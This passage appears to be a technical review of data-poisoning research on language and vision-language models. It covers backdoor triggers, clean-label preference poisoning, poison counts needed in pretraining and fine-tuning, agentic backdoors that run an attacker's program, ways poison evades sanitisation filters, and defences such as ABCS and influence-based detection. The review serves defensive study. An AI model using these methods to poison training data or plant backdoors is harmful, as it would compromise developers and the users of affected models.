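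*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) describes an attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The attacker adds correctly labelled preference pairs and makes only faint changes to their images. In one task, a pair shows a photograph of Joe Biden. The chosen response identifies him as Biden and the rejected one as Donald Trump. The attacker wants the trained model to identify Trump as Biden in ordinary photographs.

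The attack works through gradients. Let T be the model's average preference for the correct answer over the attacker's answer on photographs of Trump, measured in log-probability. After one training step of size η, T changes by approximately

−η ∇T · (g_clean + g_poison)

g_clean and g_poison are the loss gradients for the clean and poisoned pairs. The attacker can't change g_clean, but can alter the images so that g_poison points in the same direction as ∇T. Training on correct statements about Biden then lowers the model's preference for the correct answer about Trump. *Witches' Brew* used the same principle against image classifiers.

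Two other tasks made the model describe red cars as blue and red traffic lights as green. The researchers mixed the poison with 12,283 clean pairs, so a poison rate of 2% is about 246 pairs. The table gives attack success rates for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training data | Biden and Trump (2% poison) | Car colour (5%) | Traffic light (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
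| Random noise added to images | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Swapped labels | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
| DPOison-VL | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |

Keeping the preferences correct lowered the attack's result by at most four percentage points, and slightly improved it for car colours. The model remained accurate about Biden, blue cars and green lights. In a further test, poisoning 2% of the data made the same model describe junk food as healthy in 97% of cases.

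The 98% success rate comes from the traffic-light task, the easiest of the three main tasks, and from an attacker who had the victim model's exact starting weights. That access is realistic when the developer fine-tunes an open model. When Jian and Yang used the same images against three other models, success fell to between 12.5% and 20.5% on the Biden and car tasks and between 41% and 59% on the traffic-light task. The same pairs with unaltered images never exceeded 0.5%, so some of the effect transfers to other models, unlike the uncertainty of ALA's images.

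Jian and Yang did not test selectors that rank pairs by gap. A filter that removes pairs whose labels disagree with a reward model's scores should keep this poison, because its labels are correct. It's less clear whether a filter that keeps only the largest gaps would keep it. The implicit reward gap measures how far preference training has changed the model, not its confidence. If the reference model already recognises Biden with near certainty, preference training has little to add, and the gap could be close to zero. The pair could then pass a filter that keeps the smallest or mid-range gaps but fail one that keeps the largest.

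They did test three filters that look for unusual images. The filters compare each image with its nearest neighbours, using features from CLIP, a public image model, and flag the most isolated ones. The table shows how much of the poison the filters caught on the car and traffic-light tasks, with ranges for two versions of CLIP.

| Filter | Poison caught when removing 5% of images | Poison caught when removing 10% |
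|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| k-Distance | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| DAO | 0.2–0.3% | 0.8–1.0% |
| SLOF | 3.5–4.9% | 8.5–12.9% |

The best filter was about as good as random removal, and the other two removed almost only clean images. If k-Distance discards 10% of the data and only 0.3% of the poison, the poison's enrichment is 99.7 / 90 = 1.11, so filtering slightly increases the poison's share of the data. The poisoned images probably survive because they resemble one another. They all show the same kind of object, and several pairs can share one image, so they are not isolated. A selector that skips near-duplicates, as DEITA does with instruction data, might catch more of them.

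Compressing the images before training largely stopped the attack on car colours, but the other two attacks still succeeded with more poison. None of these results apply directly to text-only preference data. Rosser and colleagues had weak results with small edits to text, which suggests that correct-preference poison would be much harder to make for a language model.

### Bounds on the number of changed pairs

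Mathematical work on preference poisoning mostly uses log-linear models, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a normalising term. For a given pair, let v be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The normalising terms cancel, and the gap is

Δ = β(θ − θ_ref) · v

where θ and θ_ref are the weights of the model and its reference.

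Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) show in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that swapping a label changes the pair's gradient by βv, whatever the model's current weights. This is because the gradient is −βσ(−Δ)v before the swap and βσ(Δ)v after it, and σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ) add up to 1.

The size of the gap therefore doesn't determine how much a swap changes the gradient in such a model, but it is partly related to the direction of the change. The vector θ − θ_ref is what the model has learned from preferences, and a pair has a large gap if v is long or points the same way as that vector. Swapping those pairs most directly opposes what the model learned from the honest data. This may be why choosing pairs by gap worked so well for Pathmanathan and colleagues, although their models were not log-linear.

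A lower bound on the number of swaps follows. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at the weights the attacker wants. For training to end at those weights, the swaps have to cancel g. Each feature vector has a length of at most 1, so v has a length of at most 2 and each swap contributes at most 2β:

number of swaps ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

With β = 0.1 and ‖g‖ = 20, the attacker needs at least 100 swaps. That minimum is enough only if all the swaps push in the same direction. If their effects are at right angles to one another, the combined length grows with the square root of their number, and the attacker needs (20 / 0.2)² = 10,000. Yang and colleagues prove a general version, in which K swaps cannot succeed if

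‖g‖² > B²(K + μK(K − 1))

Here B is the largest change from a single swap, and μ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the two most similar changes align. Other things being equal, a dataset with many similar pairs is easier to attack.

Their experiments on real preference data were small. In one, they planted an attack that required swapping 7 of 50 labels, and both of their search methods found all seven. The retrained model was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the attacker's target. Because the researchers built the problem to have a solution, this result doesn't show how often one exists in practice.

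Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied attackers who add pairs instead of swapping labels. If there is no honest data, the number of pairs needed to move a DPO model a distance D from its reference is roughly

λD² / 0.28

where λ is the strength of a penalty on large weight changes. With λ = 1 and D = 10, this comes to about 360 pairs, and doubling the distance would quadruple the number. The result assumes a powerful attacker who knows everything about the training process and can write a pair of responses with any desired difference in features.

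Honest data makes the bounds much looser. The lower bound falls by one for every honest pair, so with 1,000 honest pairs in this example it is below zero and provides no information. The upper bound grows with the size of the dataset, but it shows only how many pairs are enough, and fewer might also work. It therefore doesn't establish that attackers need a number of pairs proportional to the dataset, which is what Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing.

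Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack than RLHF as the attacker's target moves further from the reference model. This seems to conflict with the experiments, in which DPO needed 0.5% poison and RLHF needed 3–4%. However, the theoretical comparison is meaningful only when there is little honest data or the target is very far from the reference model. It also concerns attackers who want to control the model's behaviour on every prompt, whereas a backdoor may require far less poison.

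Jian and Yang derive a condition that depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean pairs. Let ψ_p and ψ_c be the average amounts by which poisoned and clean pairs push the model towards the attacker's answer at the start of training. Let κ be the average push needed to reverse the model's preference in a given number of steps. The attack is certain to succeed on average over the images used to design it if

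poisoned pairs / clean pairs > (κ − ψ_c) / (ψ_p − κ)

as long as ψ_p is greater than κ and κ is greater than ψ_c. If κ = 1, ψ_c = 0 and ψ_p = 21, the ratio has to exceed 1 to 20. A pool with 1 poisoned pair for every 100 clean ones would fall short. If a selector then kept all the poison but only a tenth of the clean pairs, the ratio would become 1 to 10 and the condition would hold, even though the attacker had added nothing.

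## How many poisoned examples have to survive?

A few hundred surviving examples can be enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model, however much clean data surrounds them. Attacks that weaken refusals for every user are usually easier to dilute with clean data. A selector's effect on backdoors can therefore be judged mainly by how many poisoned examples it keeps, while for weakened refusals the poisoned share of the data matters too.

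### A near-constant number in pretraining

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer because even 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could place. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The other half had 600 million or 2 billion parameters and trained on half or double that ratio. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the researchers ran every combination three times.

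Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, and the researchers counted it as successful if the perplexity of the output rose by more than 50. It failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

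Souly and colleagues also continued training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when poison filled more of each batch (the group of examples used in one training step). The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn it. They tested batches with 10% to 50% poison and didn't expect real attacks to reach such densities, but a strict selector can produce them, as DataMan did in the Bi-QSTO experiment. An attacker planting a simple backdoor may therefore gain little when a selector raises the share of poison.

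### The same test in fine-tuning

In separate experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger was present. For every poisoned example, they added a dangerous request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

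They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The language-switching backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted this formula to the results:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. For 80% success, the formula gives k ≈ 32 when n is 1,000 and k ≈ 37 when n is 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about a sixth. Both values of k are below the measured range, so the formula is a better guide to the trend than to the exact number.

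The number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant across dataset sizes but varies much more with the learning rate. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number from 20 to 90.

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) showed in *PoisonForge* that ten poisoned examples can be enough. They added ten to 1,000 clean examples and fine-tuned twelve open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The trigger was a type of task, such as writing a poem from a title, rather than a specific phrase. When given that type of task, the model inserted a chosen word or a word from a chosen category.

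Eleven of the twelve models did this more than 70% of the time in their most vulnerable configuration, though the average over all configurations of the poem task was 38.8%. Model size made no significant difference. Repeating a fixed word five times in each poisoned example, instead of using it once, raised average success from 26.0% to 57.7%, so some poisoned examples can have much more effect than others.

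Success averaged 43.1% with LoRA but 4.7% when Sun and colleagues updated all the weights. They suggest that full fine-tuning dilutes the poison's signal, but their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, which may explain part of the gap. They didn't vary the amount of clean data, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the training data.

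### When clean data weakens the attack

The evidence on lost refusals is less clear. Li, Chen and colleagues found that more clean data made Bi-QSTO less harmful, with diminishing returns. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 1,000 examples and varied how many were harmful. The model's harmfulness score was 2.2 with no harmful examples, 16.2 with 100, 57.3 with 300 and 71.3 with 500. Because the total stayed the same, the number and share of harmful examples rose together.

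Far fewer poisoned examples can be enough when there is little clean data. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that five harmful examples in a set of 100 cut the refusal rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 92–96% to 0–10%.

A dataset with 100 harmful examples in 1,000 seems to have done less damage than one with five in 100, so neither the number nor the share of harmful examples explains both results. The two experiments used different models, measures and training settings, and these differences may matter as much as the amount of poison.

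Ordinary data does not always cancel the effect of poisoned examples. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmless instructions so that a chat model tended to refuse them, then trained the model on the original helpful answers. This also weakened its refusals of dangerous requests. The harm grew with the share of rewritten examples, and ordinary data only partly offset it.

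### Does the attacker's goal explain the difference?

A trigger lets the model keep the poisoned behaviour separate from everything else it learns, so clean examples without the trigger do little to contradict the backdoor. An attack on refusals in general has no such separation, so clean and poisoned examples both affect how the model answers ordinary requests.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. They added the same four alarming words to harmless instructions, either together at the end or scattered through the text. The model initially refused 94% of the instructions with the words at the end and 91% of those with the words scattered. After training on helpful answers, it failed to refuse 5% of dangerous requests if the words had been at the end in training, and 69% if they had been scattered. The model could apparently learn to ignore the words in a fixed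 position without changing its other refusals. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the difference is large.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Another copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the comparison prompts.

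They explain this with a regression model, and a simplified version shows how it works. Suppose the model can attribute the unusual behaviour to the task, with weight a, or to the trigger, with weight b. The poisoned examples require a + b = 1. Training also penalises large weights, by pa² for the task and qb² for the trigger, and C clean examples of the same task add a penalty of Ca². The total penalty is lowest when

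b = (C + p) / (C + p + q)

If p = 1 and q = 9, b is 0.10 without clean data and 0.91 with 90 clean examples. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour, so training links the behaviour to the trigger.

The clean data has to resemble the poison, because unrelated instruction data weakened the effect. The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a similar experiment with bird names, which kept the total amount of data the same, 600 poisoned examples produced the unwanted behaviour in 77.3% of triggered answers from a small Gemma model, while 100 produced it in only 7.7%. When Clarke and colleagues kept the number-list dataset at 30,000 examples, success peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and fell to zero when all of them were poisoned. A selector that removed most of the clean examples resembling the poison could therefore weaken this kind of backdoor,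 even while raising the poison's share of the data.

A trigger doesn't guarantee success, though. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), several GPT models learned harmful behaviour when a small share of their training data was poisoned, but most didn't learn a backdoor that involved writing insecure code. Writing insecure code may itself have been harder to learn.

### Training stage and scale

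Attacks without a trigger can also depend on the number of poisoned examples, at least in pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added short texts that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's preferred answer. The table compares two of their models, with the numbers of poisoned tokens calculated from the model sizes at about 40 training tokens per parameter.

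| Model parameters | Poison share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

At the same share of 0.001%, the larger model shifted almost four times as far. When the two models saw similar amounts of poison, they shifted by similar amounts, although the share differed tenfold. Model size also changes between the rows, so this isn't a clean test. Still, the comparison suggests that the trigger itself matters less than how much of the clean data affects the same behaviour. Few web pages compare Citroën with Renault, whereas most instruction data affects how a chat model responds to requests.

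Scale could explain some of the remaining difference. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data by a factor of 100, while Li, Chen and colleagues varied it by a factor of about three. The threefold range in the refusal experiments is too narrow to show whether adding clean data would eventually stop the attack or only weaken it up to a point.

### Does poison survive later training?

Poison planted in pretraining has to survive instruction tuning and preference learning. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened their backdoors, and that training that opposed the behaviour weakened them much faster. When they trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on at least 100 German questions with English answers, the language-switching backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. Similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia.

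*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes a backdoor that lasted much better. The researchers pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and turned each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name. The table gives the percentage of prompts, averaged over three training runs, on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

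| Trigger and model parameters | After pretraining | After supervised tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
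| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Success rose after supervised tuning because the model had not previously learned the chat format used in the test. DPO and reinforcement learning then changed the success rate very little. The largest model's final per-attempt success rate was 50.9% with the file path and 1.8% with the rare string. Results also varied between runs, with the middle-sized model's final rate on the file path ranging from 24% to 84%.

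These figures are for poison that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. Poison that demonstrated the attack in sample conversations was far less effective, with a final rate of 3.2% for the largest model and the file path. Plain prose is also harder for a filter to pick out than a fake conversation.

This backdoor probably lasted in part because nothing in the later training contradicted it. The language-switching backdoor, by contrast, faced training aimed directly at its behaviour. Graf and colleagues planted preferences that needed no trigger, and these faded under ordinary supervised tuning. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, the shift at 0.1% poison fell from 19.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Their poison faded more in larger models, while the agentic backdoor became stronger, so model size alone doesn't predict persistence.

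A backdoor may also need much more poison to survive later training than to be planted. The main agentic experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single run with 2,500, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts after all later training, compared with 20.0% in a matching run with the full dose. Those 2,500 documents contained roughly 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents. A dose that reliably plants a simple backdoor in pretraining may therefore leave a more complex one that rarely works in the finished model.

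### How much poison must an attacker supply?

If an attack needs k surviving examples and each example survives with probability r, the attacker must supply about k/r examples. With k = 250, the attacker must supply 25,000 examples when r is 1% and about 275 when r is 91%. An attacker who learns to pass the filter therefore needs only about a ninetieth as many examples.

This calculation is only illustrative, because the 250 comes from pretraining but the retention rates do not come from pretraining filters. DataMan kept 91% of the Bi-QSTO poison in a pool of 2,000 instruction examples, and Yan and colleagues' quality filter kept about 1% of the poison that inserted a line of code.

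The formula also gives an average, so an attacker who supplied that amount would fall short about half the time. For a 95% chance of at least 250 survivors, they would need about 27,700 examples at the lower rate and 284 at the higher one. These figures assume that examples survive independently, but if all the poison has a similar style, one rule could remove nearly all of it.

Graf and colleagues simulated comments on web pages to estimate how often poisoned text would survive the pretraining pipeline used for Olmo 3. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for format, language and quality. Together, these rates imply that 0.13% of attempts on random pages would succeed, so an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned documents through. If the attacker tried only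 pages with comments, about 4% of attempts would succeed, and about 6,300 would be enough.

The poison had little effect on these rates, because the filters evaluate whole pages and a comment is a small part of a page. But the inserted comments were readable questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The documents used to establish the figure of 250 were much longer and contained hundreds of random tokens. Gibberish might survive less often, and 250 short comments might not be enough to plant a backdoor. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

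## Can the selection step be made to resist an attacker who knows it?

Developers can make a selection step much harder to exploit, but the evidence is far stronger for image classifiers than for language models. The best-tested defence, ABCS, kept most backdoors out of image classifiers even when the attacker knew how it worked. Its tests did not include clean-label poison optimised to keep the model uncertain about it throughout training, and ABCS may find such poison harder to remove.

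### How optimised poison beat earlier filters

Tests against existing attacks have misled defenders before. Data sanitisation, an older defence, removes unusual examples before training. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tried existing attacks against five such filters, and none got through. They then designed attacks to evade the filters, and these defeated all five.

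Each filter removed the 5% of each class that scored as most unusual on one of these measures:

- distance from the average example of the class
- the same distance, counted only along the line between the two class averages
- loss under a model trained on all the data
- how much of the example the data's main directions of variation leave unexplained
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour

By adding 3% poison, the attacker raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, whichever filter the developer used.

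One of the two ideas the attacks combined was to place poisoned examples close together. An example with several near-copies has close neighbours, so its nearest-neighbour score is low. Its loss tends to be low too, because fitting a cluster reduces the training loss more than fitting one stray point. Years later, Jian and Yang's poisoned preference images survived nearest-neighbour filters for a similar reason.

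Clustering doesn't help against the first two filters, because 3% poison barely moves a class average. For these, Koh and colleagues turned the filter into a constraint on the attack:

maximise the trained model's test loss, subject to s(x, y) < τ for every poisoned example

Here s is the filter's score and τ is its cut-off. Bi-QSTO has the same structure, but uses a quality rating instead of s and a minimum instead of a maximum.

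The attacker gave up little to pass the filters. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common kinds of linear classifier, whatever an attacker can achieve with many different poisoned examples, they can also achieve with copies of two, one per class. Deleting duplicates wouldn't stop this, because the attacker can make the copies differ by adding small random changes.

The experiments used linear classifiers and an attacker who knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, and who wanted to cause errors in general rather than plant a backdoor. But *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) describes the same weakness in sanitisation methods that use a neural network's internal features. These methods rely on poison lying far from clean data, and an attacker can craft poison that lies close to it.

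### How ABCS chooses its data

ABCS stands for Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection, a coreset being a subset that can replace a full dataset in training. Zhao and Wressnegger designed it to keep the images with the highest cumulative entropy, because a model usually becomes confident about backdoor poison early. The method works as follows:

1. **Warm-up.** The developer trains a model on all the data for ten epochs. The average entropy of correctly classified images becomes a cut-off, and the number of images that score above it sets the size of the subset.
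2. **Training and unlearning.** For each of the next 40 epochs, the model trains on all the data again. It then partly unlearns the images about which it is more uncertain than average.
3. **Scoring.** After each round of unlearning, the method measures every image's entropy again and adds it to the running total.
4. **Retraining.** The developer keeps the images with the highest totals and trains a new model on them from scratch.

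Unlearning here means training the model briefly on softened labels. With ten classes and the standard setting, the target probability is 0.19 for the labelled class and 0.09 for each of the others. This target has an entropy of 2.27, close to the maximum of 2.30, so the model becomes even less certain about images it was already unsure of, while it stays confident about poison it has already learned. The wider gap in confidence matters most for backdoors like WaNet, which models learn slowly.

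Zhao and Wressnegger tested ABCS on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks, with 5% of the images poisoned. The attacks succeeded 1.84% of the time on average, compared with at least 95% for every attack without a defence. Average accuracy hardly changed (94.38% against 94.41%). The attacks' average success rate was between 15% and 44% against five earlier defences, each of which let at least one attack succeed more than half the time. ABCS took about as long as ordinary training, because the final model trains on only about 55% of the data.

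The worst result was 5.7%, against Adaptive Blend, an attack that hides much of the trigger in each training image and uses a more visible version at test time. The selected subset kept about 150 of the original 2,500 poisoned images, and these made up 0.54% of the subset. That is a retention rate of 6% and an enrichment of 0.11.

### Attackers who knew about ABCS

In further tests, the attacker knew the method and could choose which images to poison, which triggers to use and which labels to attach. The table gives the highest success rate in each test.

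| Attacker's strategy | Attacks tried | Highest success against ABCS |
|---|---|---|
| Poison the images with the highest cumulative entropy | 7 | 11.7% (Adaptive Blend) |
| Start with 50% poison and repeatedly drop the lowest-scoring poisoned images | 2 | 3.2% (WaNet) |
| Poison a dataset already cut to its most informative half | 4 | 4.4% (WaNet) |
| Mix four different triggers | 1 | 2.1% (WaNet trigger) |
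| Give 10% of the poison random labels | 7 | 13.9% (Adaptive Blend) |
| Give 30% of the poison random labels | 7 | 15.9% (Adaptive Blend) |
| Give 50% of the poison random labels | 7 | 30.0% (IAB) |

Choosing hard images to carry the trigger roughly doubled the success of Adaptive Blend, to 11.7%. Random labels did more damage because the trigger predicts the label less reliably when only half of the poisoned images have the target label, so the model learns it more slowly. With the Blend trigger, this often left the model more uncertain about poisoned images than about clean ones for the first 30 epochs.

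This uncertainty lowers the attack's success rate. IAB, whose trigger differs from image to image, normally succeeds at least 95% of the time without a defence. With half of the labels randomised, it succeeded 71% of the time without a defence and 30% with ABCS. Li, Koren and colleagues predicted this trade-off, though a backdoor that works 30% of the time is still serious.

The unlearning step could also help the attacker. It softens the labels of any image the model is uncertain about, so if the model is still uncertain about the poison after the warm-up, unlearning would make it more uncertain about the poison as well as the clean images. This may partly explain the random-label results, but the tests don't separate the effect of unlearning from that of slower learning.

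Zhao and Wressnegger also ran small experiments on text. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When the trigger was a rare word, ABCS reduced attack success to 4.9%, compared with 7.4% for SEEP, a defence designed for text. ABCS did slightly worse than SEEP (12.7% against 10.0%) when the trigger was a particular sentence structure.

These were still classifiers with a fixed set of answers. Instruction data has no such set, so ABCS would need a different measure of uncertainty. It would also have fewer epochs in which to accumulate scores, since the image version scores data over 40 epochs and LESS trains its selection model for four.

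### Why ALA's poison stayed uncertain

ALA's attacker made poison more uncertain than almost all the clean data, which seems to contradict the ABCS results, but the two methods measure uncertainty at different times. Zhi and colleagues tuned their images for one model whose weights the attacker knew, before it had trained on any poison. ABCS starts with a new model and adds up scores while that model learns the trigger.

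Suppose the model's rescaled entropy for a tuned image is 1 for the first five scored epochs and 0.05 for the other 35, once the model has learned the trigger. A hard clean image stays at 0.5 throughout. A selector that looks only at the first epoch would rank the poison higher. Over all 40 epochs, the poison's average is

(5 × 1 + 35 × 0.05) / 40 = 0.17

so the clean image wins easily. To match it, the attacker would have to keep the poison at maximum uncertainty for 19 of the 40 epochs.

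Two of ALA's results support this explanation. The tuned images lost their advantage on a model with different random starting weights, and rounds after the first rarely selected the remaining poison.

ABCS trains on every candidate, so every candidate must already have a label. It therefore can't replace the selector in active learning, which decides which examples are worth labelling. The attacks also differed, because ALA's attacker could not influence the labels, while most of the attacks on ABCS changed them.

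Changed labels probably make the defender's job easier. If a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", the trigger is the only simple feature that predicts the label, so training strongly favours learning it quickly. In clean-label poison, the object also predicts the label. If the object is hard to recognise and the trigger is faint, the model's prediction might stay uncertain for much longer.

The ABCS experiments included one clean-label attack, which succeeded only 0.9% of the time. Zhao and Wressnegger left it out of the test that poisoned the most uncertain images, because a clean-label attacker can use only images from the target class. They did not test an attacker who optimises clean-label images to keep their cumulative entropy high during training and also accounts for the unlearning step.

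Another defence depends on the model learning the trigger quickly. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small extra branch alongside the main network. The branch tends to learn the trigger first, and the developer removes the branch after training. Zhu and colleagues warn that the main network may learn a complex trigger if the branch doesn't learn it early, so poison that is slow to learn could threaten this defence as well.

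### Tracing poison in language models

Influence scores can also help find poisoned examples without knowing the trigger. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) measured how each training example affected a set of test sentences, then reversed the meaning of those sentences and measured again. If a clean example pushes the model towards calling a sentence positive, its influence should change sign when the sentence becomes negative. A poisoned example may have a strong influence that doesn't change, because the model learned to respond to the trigger rather than the meaning.

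One such reversal worked badly. It flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poison, a precision of 3.5%. Li then combined six ways of rewriting the test sentences and tried them on 1,000 film-review sentences, 3.3% of them poisoned:

| Method | Share of flagged examples that were poison (precision) | Share of poison flagged (recall) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag examples whose influence varies most across rewrites | 66% | 100% | 79.5% |
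| Flag examples that look suspicious under several kinds of rewrite | 100% | 91% | 95.2% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The scores are high, but the test set had only about 33 poisoned examples and the model was T5-small, which is tiny by current standards. The original idea was that the poison's influence stays the same when the meaning changes, but the first method in the table looks for influence that varies unusually.

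Evidence from larger models is weaker. On the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, memory limits ruled out the combined method, and a simple cut-off gave an F1 of 11.1%. The cut-off found all the poison, but its precision was only 5.9%. Since 5% of the dataset was poisoned, it must have flagged about 85% of the data.

In another experiment, Li poisoned 1% of a set of mathematics problems and removed the 100 examples that the method ranked as most suspicious. These included only 15 of the roughly 75 poisoned examples, yet the backdoor disappeared completely after retraining. Those 15 may have caused nearly all of the backdoor's effect, as the method is designed to find the most harmful examples, but retraining on a slightly different dataset could also have helped remove it.

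Computing time also limits the method. Scoring 1,000 examples with T5-small took up to four hours on one high-end processor. If the time grows in proportion to the data, 100,000 examples would take more than two weeks, even with that small model.

Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions also struggle when a dataset contains several backdoors. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on data with one, three or five triggers. For each triggered test prompt, they checked whether the training example ranked most influential had the same trigger. They compared three influence methods with representation similarity, which looks for training examples that produce similar activity inside the model.

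| Number of triggers | Llama 2, influence | Llama 2, similarity | Mistral, influence | Mistral, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72–73% | 100% | 79–82% | 100% |
| 3 | 33–52% | 100% | 31–39% | 100% |
| 5 | 26–43% | 100% | 16–20% | 96% |

With five triggers, influence functions did no better on Mistral than guessing among the triggers, which would be right about 20% of the time. An attacker who knows that a developer relies on influence functions could therefore use several triggers, although each would need enough poisoned examples of its own.

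Representation similarity held up much better, but it needs an example of the triggered behaviour. A developer can therefore use it to investigate a known incident, but not to screen new data for an unknown trigger. Its top match can also be correct even when the method misses most of the poison. When 8% of a dataset was openly harmful, the method's top 20 matches contained only about half of the 20 harmful examples on Llama 2 and about a sixth on Mistral.

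An attacker might also write poison that doesn't resemble the behaviour it teaches. Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers that contained no German to teach a model to answer in German. A search that starts from a German answer might not find those lists.

### Hidden cut-offs and random choice

Keeping the cut-off secret doesn't reduce data quality, but it adds little protection. An attacker who doesn't know the cut-off can aim for the highest possible score, at most giving up some potency to get it. Li, Chen and colleagues tested the same poison at filtering rates from 10% to 90%, so their attack didn't depend on knowing the rate, and most of the poison survived even the strictest filter.

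Keeping the scoring model secret can help more, as the ALA results suggest. But how much it helps depends on the score, because Bi-QSTO's poison also ranked well with quality selectors that the attacker had not used.

Zhi and colleagues suggest choosing randomly among several selection rules, or combining them, so that an attacker can't optimise for a fixed one. They didn't test this, but averaging their first-round retention rates for tuned poison gives a rough estimate. A developer who picked entropy, least confidence or margin at random would keep 72.5% of the poison on average. The attacker could probably raise that by tuning for margin as well. Training a new scoring model from random weights should help more than changing the rule, though it takes more computing time.

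Filling some places at random also gives less protection than it appears to. If half of a 100-image batch comes from the top of the ranking and the other half is random, ALA's 48 poisoned images could all fit in the ranked half. The random images dilute the poison if they replace clean images that the developer would otherwise have discarded, but here they only replace other clean images.

Random sampling weighted by score limits the attacker. In QuRating's scheme, the probability of selecting a text with rating s is proportional to exp(s/τ). A poisoned text that scores d points above a typical clean one is therefore about exp(d/τ) times as likely to be selected. For a 2-point advantage, this factor is 2.7 when τ is 2 and 55 when τ is 0.5. When poison is rare, the factor is roughly the most that the attacker can expect selection to multiply the poison's share of the data.

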